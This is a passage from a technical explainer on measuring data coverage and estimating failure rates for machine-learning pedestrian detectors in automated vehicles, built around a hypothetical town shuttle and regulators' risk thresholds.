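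Pairwise coverage is much easier to achieve. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attributes, and each pair of attributes has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 pairs of values. In general, with $n$ attributes of $v$ values each, the number of combinations of $k$ values is

$$\binom{n}{k}v^k$$

Ten attributes with four possible values each give 720 pairs of values from different attributes and 7,680 combinations of three. Each image has a value for all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 720.

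Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, generalised this into $k$-projection coverage. The developer picks $k$ attributes, ignores the rest, and checks which combinations of their values the data contain. The developer then repeats this for every possible choice of $k$ attributes. The method also lets the developer demand several data points for a combination that matters more:

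$$\mathrm{cov}_k=\frac{\sum_{\Delta}\sum_{c}\min\bigl(N_\Delta(c),\,W_\Delta(c)\bigr)}{\sum_{\Delta}\sum_{c}W_\Delta(c)}$$

Here $\Delta$ runs over the sets of $k$ attributes and $c$ over the possible combinations of their values. $N_\Delta(c)$ is the number of data points with that combination, and $W_\Delta(c)$ is the number required. The minimum stops a thousand extra images of sunny streets from making up for missing images of rain. Cheng and colleagues normally calculate $W_\Delta(c)$ by multiplying the weights of the individual values, so if rain and children each have a weight of 3, the developer needs nine images of children in the rain.

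The result depends heavily on $k$. In one example, the same six data points score 83% when $k$ is 1 and 17% when $k$ is 2.

They also tested the method on a detector for cars ahead, with six attributes such as the weather, the number of lanes and the lane the vehicle is in. Their categories give 96 combinations by my count, but a vehicle cannot be in the second lane of a one-lane road, which leaves 72 combinations and 69 pairs of attribute values. Starting with five images, their tool generated six more and reached full pairwise coverage. Those 11 images cover at most 15% of the 72 combinations.

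The calculation needs rules that exclude impossible combinations of conditions, since otherwise coverage could never reach 100%. But a wrong rule can exclude a combination that does occur. If the shuttle's developer declares that people carry umbrellas only in rain, coverage can reach 100% without any image of a person carrying a parasol in sunshine.

### A failure that needs three conditions

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses pedestrians only when a low sun, a wet road that reflects it and dark clothing coincide. The developer runs four tests:

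| Test | Sun | Road | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | wet | bright |
| 2 | low | dry | dark |
| 3 | high | wet | dark |
| 4 | high | dry | bright |

The four tests include every pair of values, so pairwise coverage is 100%, and the detector passes all four. But none of them combines low sun, a wet road and dark clothing. The shuttle will encounter this combination on the first bright winter morning after rain, when commuters in dark coats cross Station Road.

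Covering every triple of conditions would have caught this failure, but not one that needs four conditions. It also takes more images. Any three attributes with four values each have 64 combinations, so a set of 30 images must miss more than half of them. Engineers cannot tell by inspecting a neural network how many conditions its failures require, so they have no principled way to decide how many conditions to cover in combination.

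A single image per combination is also weak evidence about a detector that makes occasional errors in all conditions. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of pedestrians in a given condition, the developer needs 59 independent images without a miss. Doing this for every pair of values takes at least 944 images, and for every triple at least 3,776. Even then, as Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, the overall score from a combinatorial test set is not a failure rate, because the set does not reflect how often each combination occurs.

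### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers measure coverage in the network instead of in the data. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. The idea comes from code coverage in ordinary software testing, where engineers check that their tests execute every line of code. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, which runs much the same code whatever image it receives. *DeepXplore* found neuron coverage to be a much better measure of how comprehensive a test set is.

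The share of neurons that the images activate does not show whether those images cover the ODD. Cheng and colleagues object that developers cannot assign a meaning to an individual neuron and can only try to work it out afterwards. Images of sunny streets might activate every neuron in the shuttle's detector and still give the developer no evidence about rain.

Neuron coverage might be worth measuring anyway if test sets with more of it exposed more failures. Most of the evidence is against this:

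- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with scores for how well networks withstand small changes to their inputs. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with another.
- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images with different shares of adversarial images, which someone has altered to fool the network. A more elaborate coverage measure had a correlation of −0.54 with that share, so sets with more misleading images tended to score lower.
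- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated neuron coverage and several refinements of it with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator.

On the other side, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that test sets covering more "critical pathways" through a network had higher failure rates in every model it examined. Because this measure concentrates on pathways that an analysis has already singled out, it may well help engineers find where a network is weak, but it does not show which weather or road users the tests left out. Debate over newer criteria continues. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one that accounts for a network's layers and the distribution of its activations.

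### Saturation curves

No dataset contains every scenario, so developers also try to estimate how much theirs is missing. They can plot the number of scenario classes found against the amount of data recorded. At first almost every recording adds a class, and later the curve flattens. If the curve is still rising steeply when recording stops, they probably stopped too early.

Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, drew such curves for traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran 100 simulations of five minutes each and analysed each one from the viewpoint of every vehicle in it. This produced 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. They then classified the same segments with several models, from a simple description of the road to a full model of 

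road, traffic and weather.

| Features in the model | Share of possible classes seen |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in different surroundings | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

Coverage of roads, lanes and signs reached 100% after 12,233 segments, about a tenth of the data. With all the features included, 3,702 classes never appeared, and the data covered barely a quarter of the full combinations. Pairwise coverage was nearly complete, with only five pairs of features never appearing together. Some of the missing classes may be practically impossible, but the figure does not show how many.

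More driving of the same kind would probably add little, because the traffic was very repetitive. In the model of roads and other road users, three-quarters of the segments fell into 15 classes. The maps also limited which situations could occur, since their only junction with a yield sign was on a small side road where the simulation never produced heavy traffic.

A flat curve therefore shows only that the current way of collecting data has stopped producing new classes. If the shuttle's developer films from May to August, the curve may be flat by July and climb again if filming resumes in November.

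Comparing a dataset with another source can reveal gaps that a saturation curve does not show. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) searched for 18 hand-defined traffic patterns in 17,000 real scenes from six US cities and 2,050 scenes from CARLA. One pattern, a cut-out at an intersection (the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane), appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, or about six scenes. A developer who only checked whether each pattern appeared would count it as covered. Patterns that were common in both sources also differed in detail. In one, the simulation had hardly any neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second (43 to 54 km/h). The 18 patterns reached an overall coverage of 62%, so much of the traffic matched none of them.

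Data can also cover most of the operating range but represent parts of it at the wrong frequencies. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined 1.97 million rows of simulated data on aircraft encounters. They divided the range of altitude differences between the two aircraft into 100 bins, and the data filled nearly 90% of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the distribution they assumed for real operation spread out to 2,800 feet in either direction.

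### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind, which a saturation curve does not give directly. The mathematician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose the shuttle's developer records 10,000 encounters with other road users and sorts them into kinds, 40 of which appear exactly once. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear once and $n$ is the number of encounters, the estimated probability that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is

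$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{40}{10{,}000}=0.4\%$$

This works because each recorded encounter can stand in for the next one on the road. If the developer removes each of the 10,000 encounters in turn and checks whether the other 9,999 include another of its kind, exactly 40 will have no match.

If the shuttle had 500 encounters a day, about two would be of an unseen kind. Many of these would be harmless, such as a man carrying a ladder whom the detector finds easily. But the developer has to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The Good–Turing estimate gives only the frequency of unseen kinds, so the developer would still have to estimate how often the shuttle handles them badly, without any examples.

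The estimate can also be off by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about $0.62/n$, whatever the true distribution. For 10,000 encounters, the typical error is therefore about 0.8 percentage points in the worst case, twice the estimate. With only 40 kinds appearing once, the error is usually much smaller, around 0.1 percentage points.

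A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the encounters are independent random draws from the same conditions the shuttle will meet later. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) makes the same assumption when it applies the idea to training data. But real recordings come in clusters. If the developer films on carnival day, people walking behind the band may account for 60 encounters in one afternoon. This kind of encounter then does not count as rare, although the developer saw it on only one day.

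One remedy is to count days instead. If 12 kinds each appeared on only one of 100 randomly chosen days, the developer should expect about 0.12 new kinds on the next day, or roughly one new kind every eight days. Neither calculation helps if the future differs from the recordings, for example because the hospital opens a new clinic. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* makes the general point that people can measure probabilities only when they know the possible outcomes and what produces them.

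### What counts as a kind

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides the encounters into kinds. If the only kinds are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", each appears thousands of times and the estimated chance of something new is zero. If the developer records everyone's exact height, clothing and position, all 10,000 encounters are unique and the estimate is 100%. The 0.4% lies between these extremes because the developer decided which differences matter.

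In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect with recordings from motion sensors worn during activities such as walking. They extended the idea of unseen kinds to kinds with too few examples. They divided 1,533 five-second recordings from two people into 14 states by activity alone, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. With each refinement, a larger share of the same recordings fell in states with too few examples.

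When they divided another set of sensor recordings into still finer states, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis, and conclude that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use. The match seems weak support for this, since they chose how finely to divide the states in both cases. They also calculated these shares from observed frequencies, which gives no weight to states that never appeared.

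Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, found a similar dependence in driving data. They calculated how many scenarios a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it includes every known category and a hypothetical new one of a given frequency. They used a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenarios from the highD dataset into 64, 128 or 253 categories.

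| Categories | Scenarios needed if the new category is 1 in 1,000 | Scenarios needed if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

By the 1-in-1,000 standard, 9,841 scenarios are more than enough for 64 categories but only a third of what is needed for 128. The number needed probably rises so sharply because some categories contain only one scenario. Finding one such category among 9,841 scenarios with 95% confidence would take about 29,500 random draws. When the hypothetical category is as rare as 1 in 100,000, its rarity largely determines how many scenarios are needed, and the number of known categories hardly matters.

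These figures are approximate because the researchers ran fewer simulations than their own formula required. They had also balanced the data so that lane changes were about twice as common as staying in lane. Lane changes are much rarer than that on a motorway, so the figures do not directly show how much ordinary driving a developer would need to record. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. Too few would group dissimilar scenarios together, and too many would make completeness very hard to show.

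### Different demands on training and test data

The detector learns from the training data, so those data need enough examples of every condition it has to handle, including rare ones. The developer may include many more wheelchair users than the shuttle will meet on an average day. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) measures this kind of coverage by counting how many types of road situation appear in the data used to train a route planner.

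The training images should also resemble those from the shuttle's own cameras. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) treats the sensor configuration as part of a dataset's description, because a network trained on images from passenger cars may work less well from another viewpoint. If the shuttle's camera sits a metre higher than a car's, a public dataset recorded from cars could cover every attribute in the ODD model and still be a poor source of training images.

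The test data have to show how well the detector works on images it did not learn from. According to Stefani and colleagues, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for completeness and representativeness requirements for the training data, the validation data used to check the model during development, and the test data. The test set must cover the whole ODD to the necessary level. EASA also expects the sets to be independent samples, which Stefani and colleagues assumed without checking.

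Developers can easily lose this independence by accident. If the developer films one woman crossing Hospital Lane and randomly divides the video frames between the training and test sets, nearly identical pictures of her will end up in both. The detector can then score well by recognising her coat. The motion-sensor study by Pal and colleagues may have had a similar problem, because each five-second recording overlapped the next by half and 30% of the recordings served as test data. Unless the researchers kept neighbouring recordings together, most of the test recordings shared data with a training recording. The shuttle's developer can avoid this by keeping all the footage from a given day or street in one set.

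A test set also loses its independence when developers learn from it. If testing shows that the detector misses people with umbrellas, the developers should add images of such people to the training data, but they then need new test images to check whether the change worked. Wiesbrock proposes that testers work independently of the developers and treat the system as a black box.

Training and test sets both need accurate labels, but label errors affect them differently. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the labellers and the detector both miss the same 20 in deep shadow. If the detector finds 940 of the 980 labelled pedestrians, its measured recall is 96%, but its true recall is 94%. It would pass a test requiring 95% recall because the 20 unlabelled pedestrians are not counted as misses.

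Labels for conditions can also be wrong. De Gelder and colleagues warn that measured coverage can rise when software detects scenarios that did not happen, and fall when it misses scenarios that did. If a program mistakes wet roads for icy ones, the developer may believe the data cover ice when they contain none.

Mistakes in the labelling instructions are harder to notice. If the instructions limit labels to people who are standing or walking, the detector may learn to ignore wheelchair users. If the test set is labelled under the same instructions, ignoring wheelchair users will not lower the detector's score, however many of them appear in the images.

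## Estimating failure rates when the frequency of conditions is unknown

A test set with correct labels that covers every modelled condition can still give the wrong failure rate if it contains those conditions in the wrong proportions. Suppose the town wants the shuttle to run in the evening as well, so the developer adds darkness to the ODD and tests the detector again. The figures in this example are invented, and we assume that it rains only at night to simplify the calculation.

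| Condition | Pedestrians missed | Share of test set | Share of encounters in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 0.1% | 90% | 80% |
| Dry night | 0.5% | 9% | 15% |
| Rainy night | 4% | 1% | 5% |

To get the overall miss rate, the developer multiplies each condition's miss rate by its share and adds up the results:

$$\text{Test: } 0.90\times0.1\%+0.09\times0.5\%+0.01\times4\%=0.175\%$$

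$$\text{Operation: } 0.80\times0.1\%+0.15\times0.5\%+0.05\times4\%=0.355\%$$

With a limit of 0.25%, the detector passes the test but exceeds the limit in use, where it misses pedestrians at twice the rate estimated from the test.

More than half of the misses in operation happen on rainy nights, although only one encounter in 20 does. If dry nights stay at 15% of encounters, the detector meets the limit only while rainy nights make up less than about 2.3%. The developer therefore needs to know whether the true share is 2% or 3%. The weather service cannot supply this figure because it records hours of rain, not encounters with pedestrians. Many people stay in when it rains, but the hospital's night shift walks to the station in any weather.

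### Correcting the proportions

A developer who knows the operational shares needs no new images. The developer can keep the measured miss rate for each condition and replace the test shares with the operational shares, which is equivalent to counting each rainy-night result five times and each dry-daylight result 0.89 times. This gives the correct 0.355%.

The corrected figure is less certain, though. In a test set of 20,000 encounters, only 200 are on rainy nights, and the detector misses the pedestrian in about eight of them. One more or one fewer miss would noticeably change the result. The corrected estimate is only about as precise as an estimate from 6,000 encounters collected in the right proportions.

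Now suppose that a low sun shines into the camera in 1% of encounters, and the detector misses 20% of pedestrians when it does. Nobody has modelled the height of the sun, and the developer filmed the daylight images around noon. The true miss rate is

$$0.99\times0.355\%+0.01\times20\%\approx0.55\%$$

Reweighting still gives 0.355% because the table has no row for low sun and the test set has no low-sun images to weight more heavily. If the developer had filmed at random times of day, the dry-daylight images would have included some with low sun, and these would have raised the miss rate in that row even if nobody had identified low sun as the cause. So reweighting works only if the test images within each condition are a fair sample of that condition.

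ISO 21448 offers a cautious way to handle a condition whose frequency the developer knows only roughly. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, the developer estimates how often the condition occurs and how often the system fails in it, and takes an upper limit for each. Suppose the developer is 97.5% confident that rainy nights make up at most 7% of encounters, and 97.5% confident that the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians on those nights. Multiplying the two limits gives a maximum of 0.35% of all encounters affected by rainy-night misses. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and these chances add up to at most 5%, so the developer can be at least 95% confident in the result.

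That bound is already above the 0.25% limit. The developer could collect more rainy-night data to tighten it. Taking rainy nights out of the ODD instead would lower the miss rate for the modelled conditions to about 0.16%, but neither step would address the low sun.

### Probabilistic ontologies

The shuttle's table has three rows, but a realistic ODD has far too many combinations of conditions to write down a frequency for each. Wiesbrock proposes calculating these frequencies with what he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology here lists the things in an environment, their attributes and the possible values, and so divides all situations into classes. The extension gives each class a probability.

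He uses a program that tells cats from dogs to show why testers need the probabilities. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both calculate correctly, but their results differ because their samples contain different proportions of cats and dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%.

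The usual tool for such a model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each attribute has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the attributes it depends on. Those tables are laborious to fill in and have to be redone whenever someone splits a category. Wiesbrock asks engineers for simpler inputs. They specify how often each value occurs overall (its marginal frequency) and describe the dependencies with rules or rough curves. An algorithm then computes the network.

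In the shuttle example, 20% of encounters happen at night and 5% in rain. If the two were independent, rainy nights would make up 1% of encounters, the same as their share of the test set. Once the engineers add the rule that it rains only at night, the share must be 5%. If they had left out this rule and assumed independence, they would have missed that the test set has too few rainy nights.

Looser dependencies require more mathematics. Temperature tends to rise until around midday and then fall, which engineers can describe with a curve. Many joint distributions of temperature and time of day have the right marginal frequencies, so the algorithm picks the one that keeps temperatures closest to the curve. A noise setting then lets temperatures vary around the curve without changing the marginal frequencies.

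Testers draw classes at random according to their probabilities and turn each one into a concrete case. For example, a "fast" train, defined as one travelling at 50 to 150 km/h, might become one at 87 km/h. Because the cases are random draws from the modelled operation, the share that fails is an estimate of the failure rate. The number of tests needed to estimate a failure rate $\hat p$ to within a margin $d$ is

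$$n\ge\left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2\hat p$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring the shuttle's 0.355% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 55,000 tests. The detector passes if the measured rate is below the limit by more than the margin.

Wiesbrock also gives a rule for telling a good system from a bad one. If the limit is 0.25% of pedestrians missed, a developer needs about 12,600 tests to have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a detector that misses half as many as the limit allows, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is exactly at the limit.

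Both rules account only for random sampling error. If the engineers wrongly assume that rainy nights make up 1% of operating conditions, 55,000 tests will give a very precise but incorrect estimate of the failure rate.

The same model also lets testers check part of the population separately. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate and light-skinned people far less often than allowed, so the average roughly meets the limit. To check each group against the limit, testers fix skin colour in the model and draw the other attributes from that group's probabilities.

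The approach depends on dividing situations finely enough that the detector fails about equally often throughout each class. "Dry daylight" is too broad because it includes both noon and low sun. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically, but argues that an approximate model is better than none. In his earlier experiments with a simple example, rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial test sets.

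### Where the probabilities come from

Wiesbrock's main example is a self-driving train. He models the weather, the track, signals, road crossings, stations, woods and cars. A track has three to seven sections, each with a length, curvature and direction. High-speed lines tend to have longer and straighter sections than urban ones, which he describes as a linear dependency. The network then generates random tracks with signals and traffic, and a simple simulation draws them.

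The probabilities vary a lot in quality:

| Part of the model | Source of the probabilities |
|---|---|
| Wind speed | Meteorological tables, summarised by a standard distribution |
| Rain and fog | An internet search or a meteorological institute |
| Seasons | A quarter of the year each |
| Types of line | Railway institutes |
| Length and curvature of sections | Railway institutes, assuming that they have the data |
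| Left and right curves | Half each, by symmetry |
| Positions of signals and road crossings | Every position equally likely |
| Movements of cars | Every option equally likely |

The best evidence concerns the wind, which probably matters least. The model uses default car speeds, which affect whether a car is on the crossing when the train arrives, and it leaves out that drivers slow down near a crossing. Wiesbrock leaves pedestrians for the reader to model, although his example of a requirement is that a train should detect 99.9999% of people on the tracks.

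This is reasonable for demonstrating a modelling method, and a railway company could replace many of the defaults with figures from its own records. It would still struggle to find out how often people walk on the line at night, because nobody counts the people drivers don't see. A default and a well-measured frequency also look the same in the finished network unless the engineers record the strength of the evidence separately, for example with subjective logic.

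AI-LOK, a research project on rail automation, used a rudimentary version of the model to produce test cases for an object detector. Wiesbrock says the next step is a thorough trial on a real AI system. It will be hard to know how much the defaults matter until someone compares a predicted failure rate with the rate in service.

### Scenario-based risk estimates

A miss rate treats every missed pedestrian alike, including one who is still safely on the pavement. Scenario-based methods estimate the harm instead. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, add up the risk from every scenario $s$ in the ODD:

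$$R=\sum_s \lambda_s\cdot P(\text{crash}\mid s)\cdot E(\text{harm}\mid \text{crash},s)$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is the exposure, meaning how many times the scenario occurs per hour of driving. It comes from recordings of vehicles on the road. The probability of a crash and the expected harm come from simulations.

Suppose someone steps out between parked vans once in every 50 hours of the shuttle's driving. In simulations, one such case in 2,000 ends in a collision, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury. These cases then add one serious injury per million hours of driving. This rate is easier to explain to a town council than a detector's recall, and Op den Camp and de Gelder say that road authorities want results they can explain to politicians and the public.

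The calculation can go wrong when one cause affects several of its terms. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, gives rain as an example. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the car tends to detect obstacles late when it also needs longer to stop.

The effect can be large. Suppose the road is wet in 10% of the shuttle's encounters between the vans:

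| | Dry road | Wet road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle reacts too late | 0.05% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Late reaction ends in a collision | 45% | 95% | 50% |

Multiplying the two averages gives the collision rate of one in 2,000, or 0.05%. Calculating wet and dry roads separately gives 0.0725%, so the averages understate the risk by almost a third. BMW's method is to build a network of causes that includes shared influences such as road wetness, then simulate the scenario many times with values sampled from that network.

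An earlier case study by de Gelder and others estimated exposure from experienced human drivers following a set route. This method has the problem that Putze and colleagues found in ISO's example, because exposure depends partly on the automated vehicle. A cautious shuttle that crawls past parked vans may encourage people to step out in front of it when they would not step out in front of a bus.

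The simulations need checking too. Op den Camp and de Gelder want developers to document the validation of every tool they use, including the models of sensors, vehicles and people, but do not specify a validation method. The sum still omits any scenario that nobody has identified.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

Developers use such indirect estimates partly because direct ones need so much data. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how many labelled images it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safe enough, using fatal accidents in Germany as the benchmark. They assumed that people want automated cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. In the most favourable case, the test would need 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost more than €1 trillion.

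One alternative is to learn from near-crashes, which are much more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving, recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about unusually large or small values, can be used to extrapolate from near-crashes to crashes.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) sets out the steps for estimating how often crashes happen. Researchers measure the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed course or speed. They keep the values below a threshold and fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how these values become rarer towards zero. A time of zero is a crash, so the part of the curve at or beyond zero gives the probability of a crash. They then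 scale the result up from the observation period to a year.

If the threshold is $s$ seconds, the probability that a near miss is in fact a crash is

$$P(\text{crash}\mid\text{near miss})=\left(1+\frac{\xi s}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ describes the spread of the values and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. Suppose the shuttles have 1,000 near misses in a year, with $s=1.5$ and $\sigma=0.3$. If $\xi$ is close to 0, the formula predicts about seven crashes. It predicts 17 if $\xi$ is 0.1 and only one if $\xi$ is −0.1. At −0.2 it predicts that crashes never happen. The developer has to estimate $\xi$ from the most extreme near misses, of which there are few.

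Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and others applied the method to everyday driving and got crash probabilities consistent with accident statistics, using far less driving than a failure-free test needs. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a crash. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and others recently used data from automated vehicles' own sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

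The shuttle's own sensors would be a poor source of data on near misses. If the detector fails to detect a woman at the kerb and the shuttle passes close to her, the shuttle's records may contain no near miss. The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a vehicle that brakes slightly late, but less so for one that never brakes because it has not detected anyone.

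### Redundant sensors

A vehicle with several sensors can be much safer than a vehicle that relies on any one of them, and its developer can test each sensor separately. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a car has a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times.

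Since zero misses in 1,000 encounters does not prove that a sensor never fails, the framework adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters. The three estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the system only as a whole would take around 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, about 100 times as many as when each sensor's misses are counted. Gottschalk and colleagues' formulas give an even larger reduction. In their most favourable case, two independent systems would need about 28,700 times less test data than one.

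The calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. The BMW framework notes that radar and laser scanners both sometimes fail to separate a stationary object from its background. If, in one encounter in 10,000, both sensors miss a pedestrian standing still against a wall, the chance of failure is about ten times the calculated one. The test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because there is a 90% chance that it includes no such pedestrian.

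Gottschalk and colleagues tested the independence assumption on neural networks that classify small images, such as handwritten characters. The networks had different training data, designs and starting weights, but the correlation between their errors was still close to 0.60. If two networks are each wrong in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in about one case in 166, so the second network hardly helps.

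Training the networks to make different mistakes removed the correlation on average but made each network worse. Giving them different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the promised saving. The experiments used small academic datasets, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two networks looking at the same picture. Still, a developer who wants to claim a hundredfold saving has to show that the sensors' failures are nearly independent, which may itself take a lot of data.

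### Prior knowledge, early stopping and simulation

Bayesian statistics lets a developer start from existing knowledge by expressing a belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updating it with the test results. Betschinske and colleagues show that a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires the same test distance as the usual failure-free test. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero. In the emergency-braking example, it would cut the distance for 95% confidence from 11.5 million km to about 7.4 million km without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less testing.

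Experience with an earlier version is a better reason to start with an optimistic prior. If the previous model drove 5 million km without braking unnecessarily, the developer might want to count that distance towards the new test. But a small software change can greatly alter behaviour, as Waymo's school-bus fault suggests. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for deciding how much of the old evidence still applies.

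Sequential testing lets the developer check results as they come in and stop as soon as they are clear enough. This is useful when some failures occur, since the developer does not have to start again after each one. It rarely shortens a test without failures. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the shortest possible sequential test is shorter than the ordinary one only if the developer accepts a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough.

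The developer can also use importance sampling, which means testing more often where failures are likely and reweighting the results. For the three conditions in the shuttle's table, the best split would be about 55% dry daylight, 23% dry nights and 21% rainy nights. With that split, 12,000 encounters would give the same precision as 20,000 in the operational proportions. However, the weights are the frequencies that the developer is unsure of. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used importance sampling to justify a shorter road test.

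Simulation could reduce road testing the most. Many developers already replay old recordings through new software so that they don't have to repeat a road test after every change. The recordings become much less useful if the developer moves the camera or fits a sharper one, because the detector then receives different images. In 2021 a company announced a system for converting old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details or validation.

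In entirely simulated scenarios, testers can try only some values, such as pedestrians walking at 3, 4 and 5 km/h. They assume that the system's behaviour changes smoothly between those values, as developers do with training examples. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption does not generally hold. They also found no published threshold for how much of an ODD a set of simulated scenarios has to cover.

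### Why road tests remain necessary

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing road testing for how well developers can quantify the saving, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing, and how much access to the system's internals each one needs. They found that all ten had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They think approaches that study the events leading up to a failure, such as extreme value analysis, are the most valuable because developers also learn something about the system from them.

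A road test can reveal failures in conditions that nobody thought of beforehand, such as low sun. If the shuttle runs with a safety driver at randomly chosen times, 1,000 encounters with pedestrians will include about ten with the sun in the camera, and the detector will miss about two of those ten pedestrians. To find these failures, the trial has to include winter mornings, and someone has to check the recordings for people the detector missed.

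Such a trial can measure misses, which are fairly common, but deaths and serious injuries are far too rare for it to measure. Betschinske and colleagues consider the distance that the usual calculation requires infeasible for vehicles with higher levels of automation. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much road testing as a Level 2 system, which a human driver supervises at all times. Companies can drive that distance, but it does not follow from the calculation.

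## When regulators, operators and the public accept different risks

Suppose a long road test shows beyond doubt that the shuttle's detector misses 0.355% of pedestrians, the figure from the earlier example. The operator wants to start the service because it accepts a miss rate of up to 0.5%. The town refuses because its limit is 0.25%. The residents along the route want the detector to meet the town's limit in every condition, but it misses 0.5% of pedestrians on dry nights and 4% on rainy ones. All three have the same evidence, and a bigger test would not settle their disagreement.

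### Four disagreements

The operator and the town use the same measure of risk and disagree only about how much to accept, which makes this the simplest kind of dispute.

The operator and the town could also agree on a rule but disagree about the baseline. Suppose both want the shuttle to be twice as safe as a human driver. The operator may mean the average driver, who in the earlier example kills one person per 10 million km, while the town may mean its minibus drivers, who kill one per 20 million km. The limit is then one death per 20 million km for the operator and one per 40 million km for the town. When the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on a safety standard, they offered three baselines: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated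 vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, all respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

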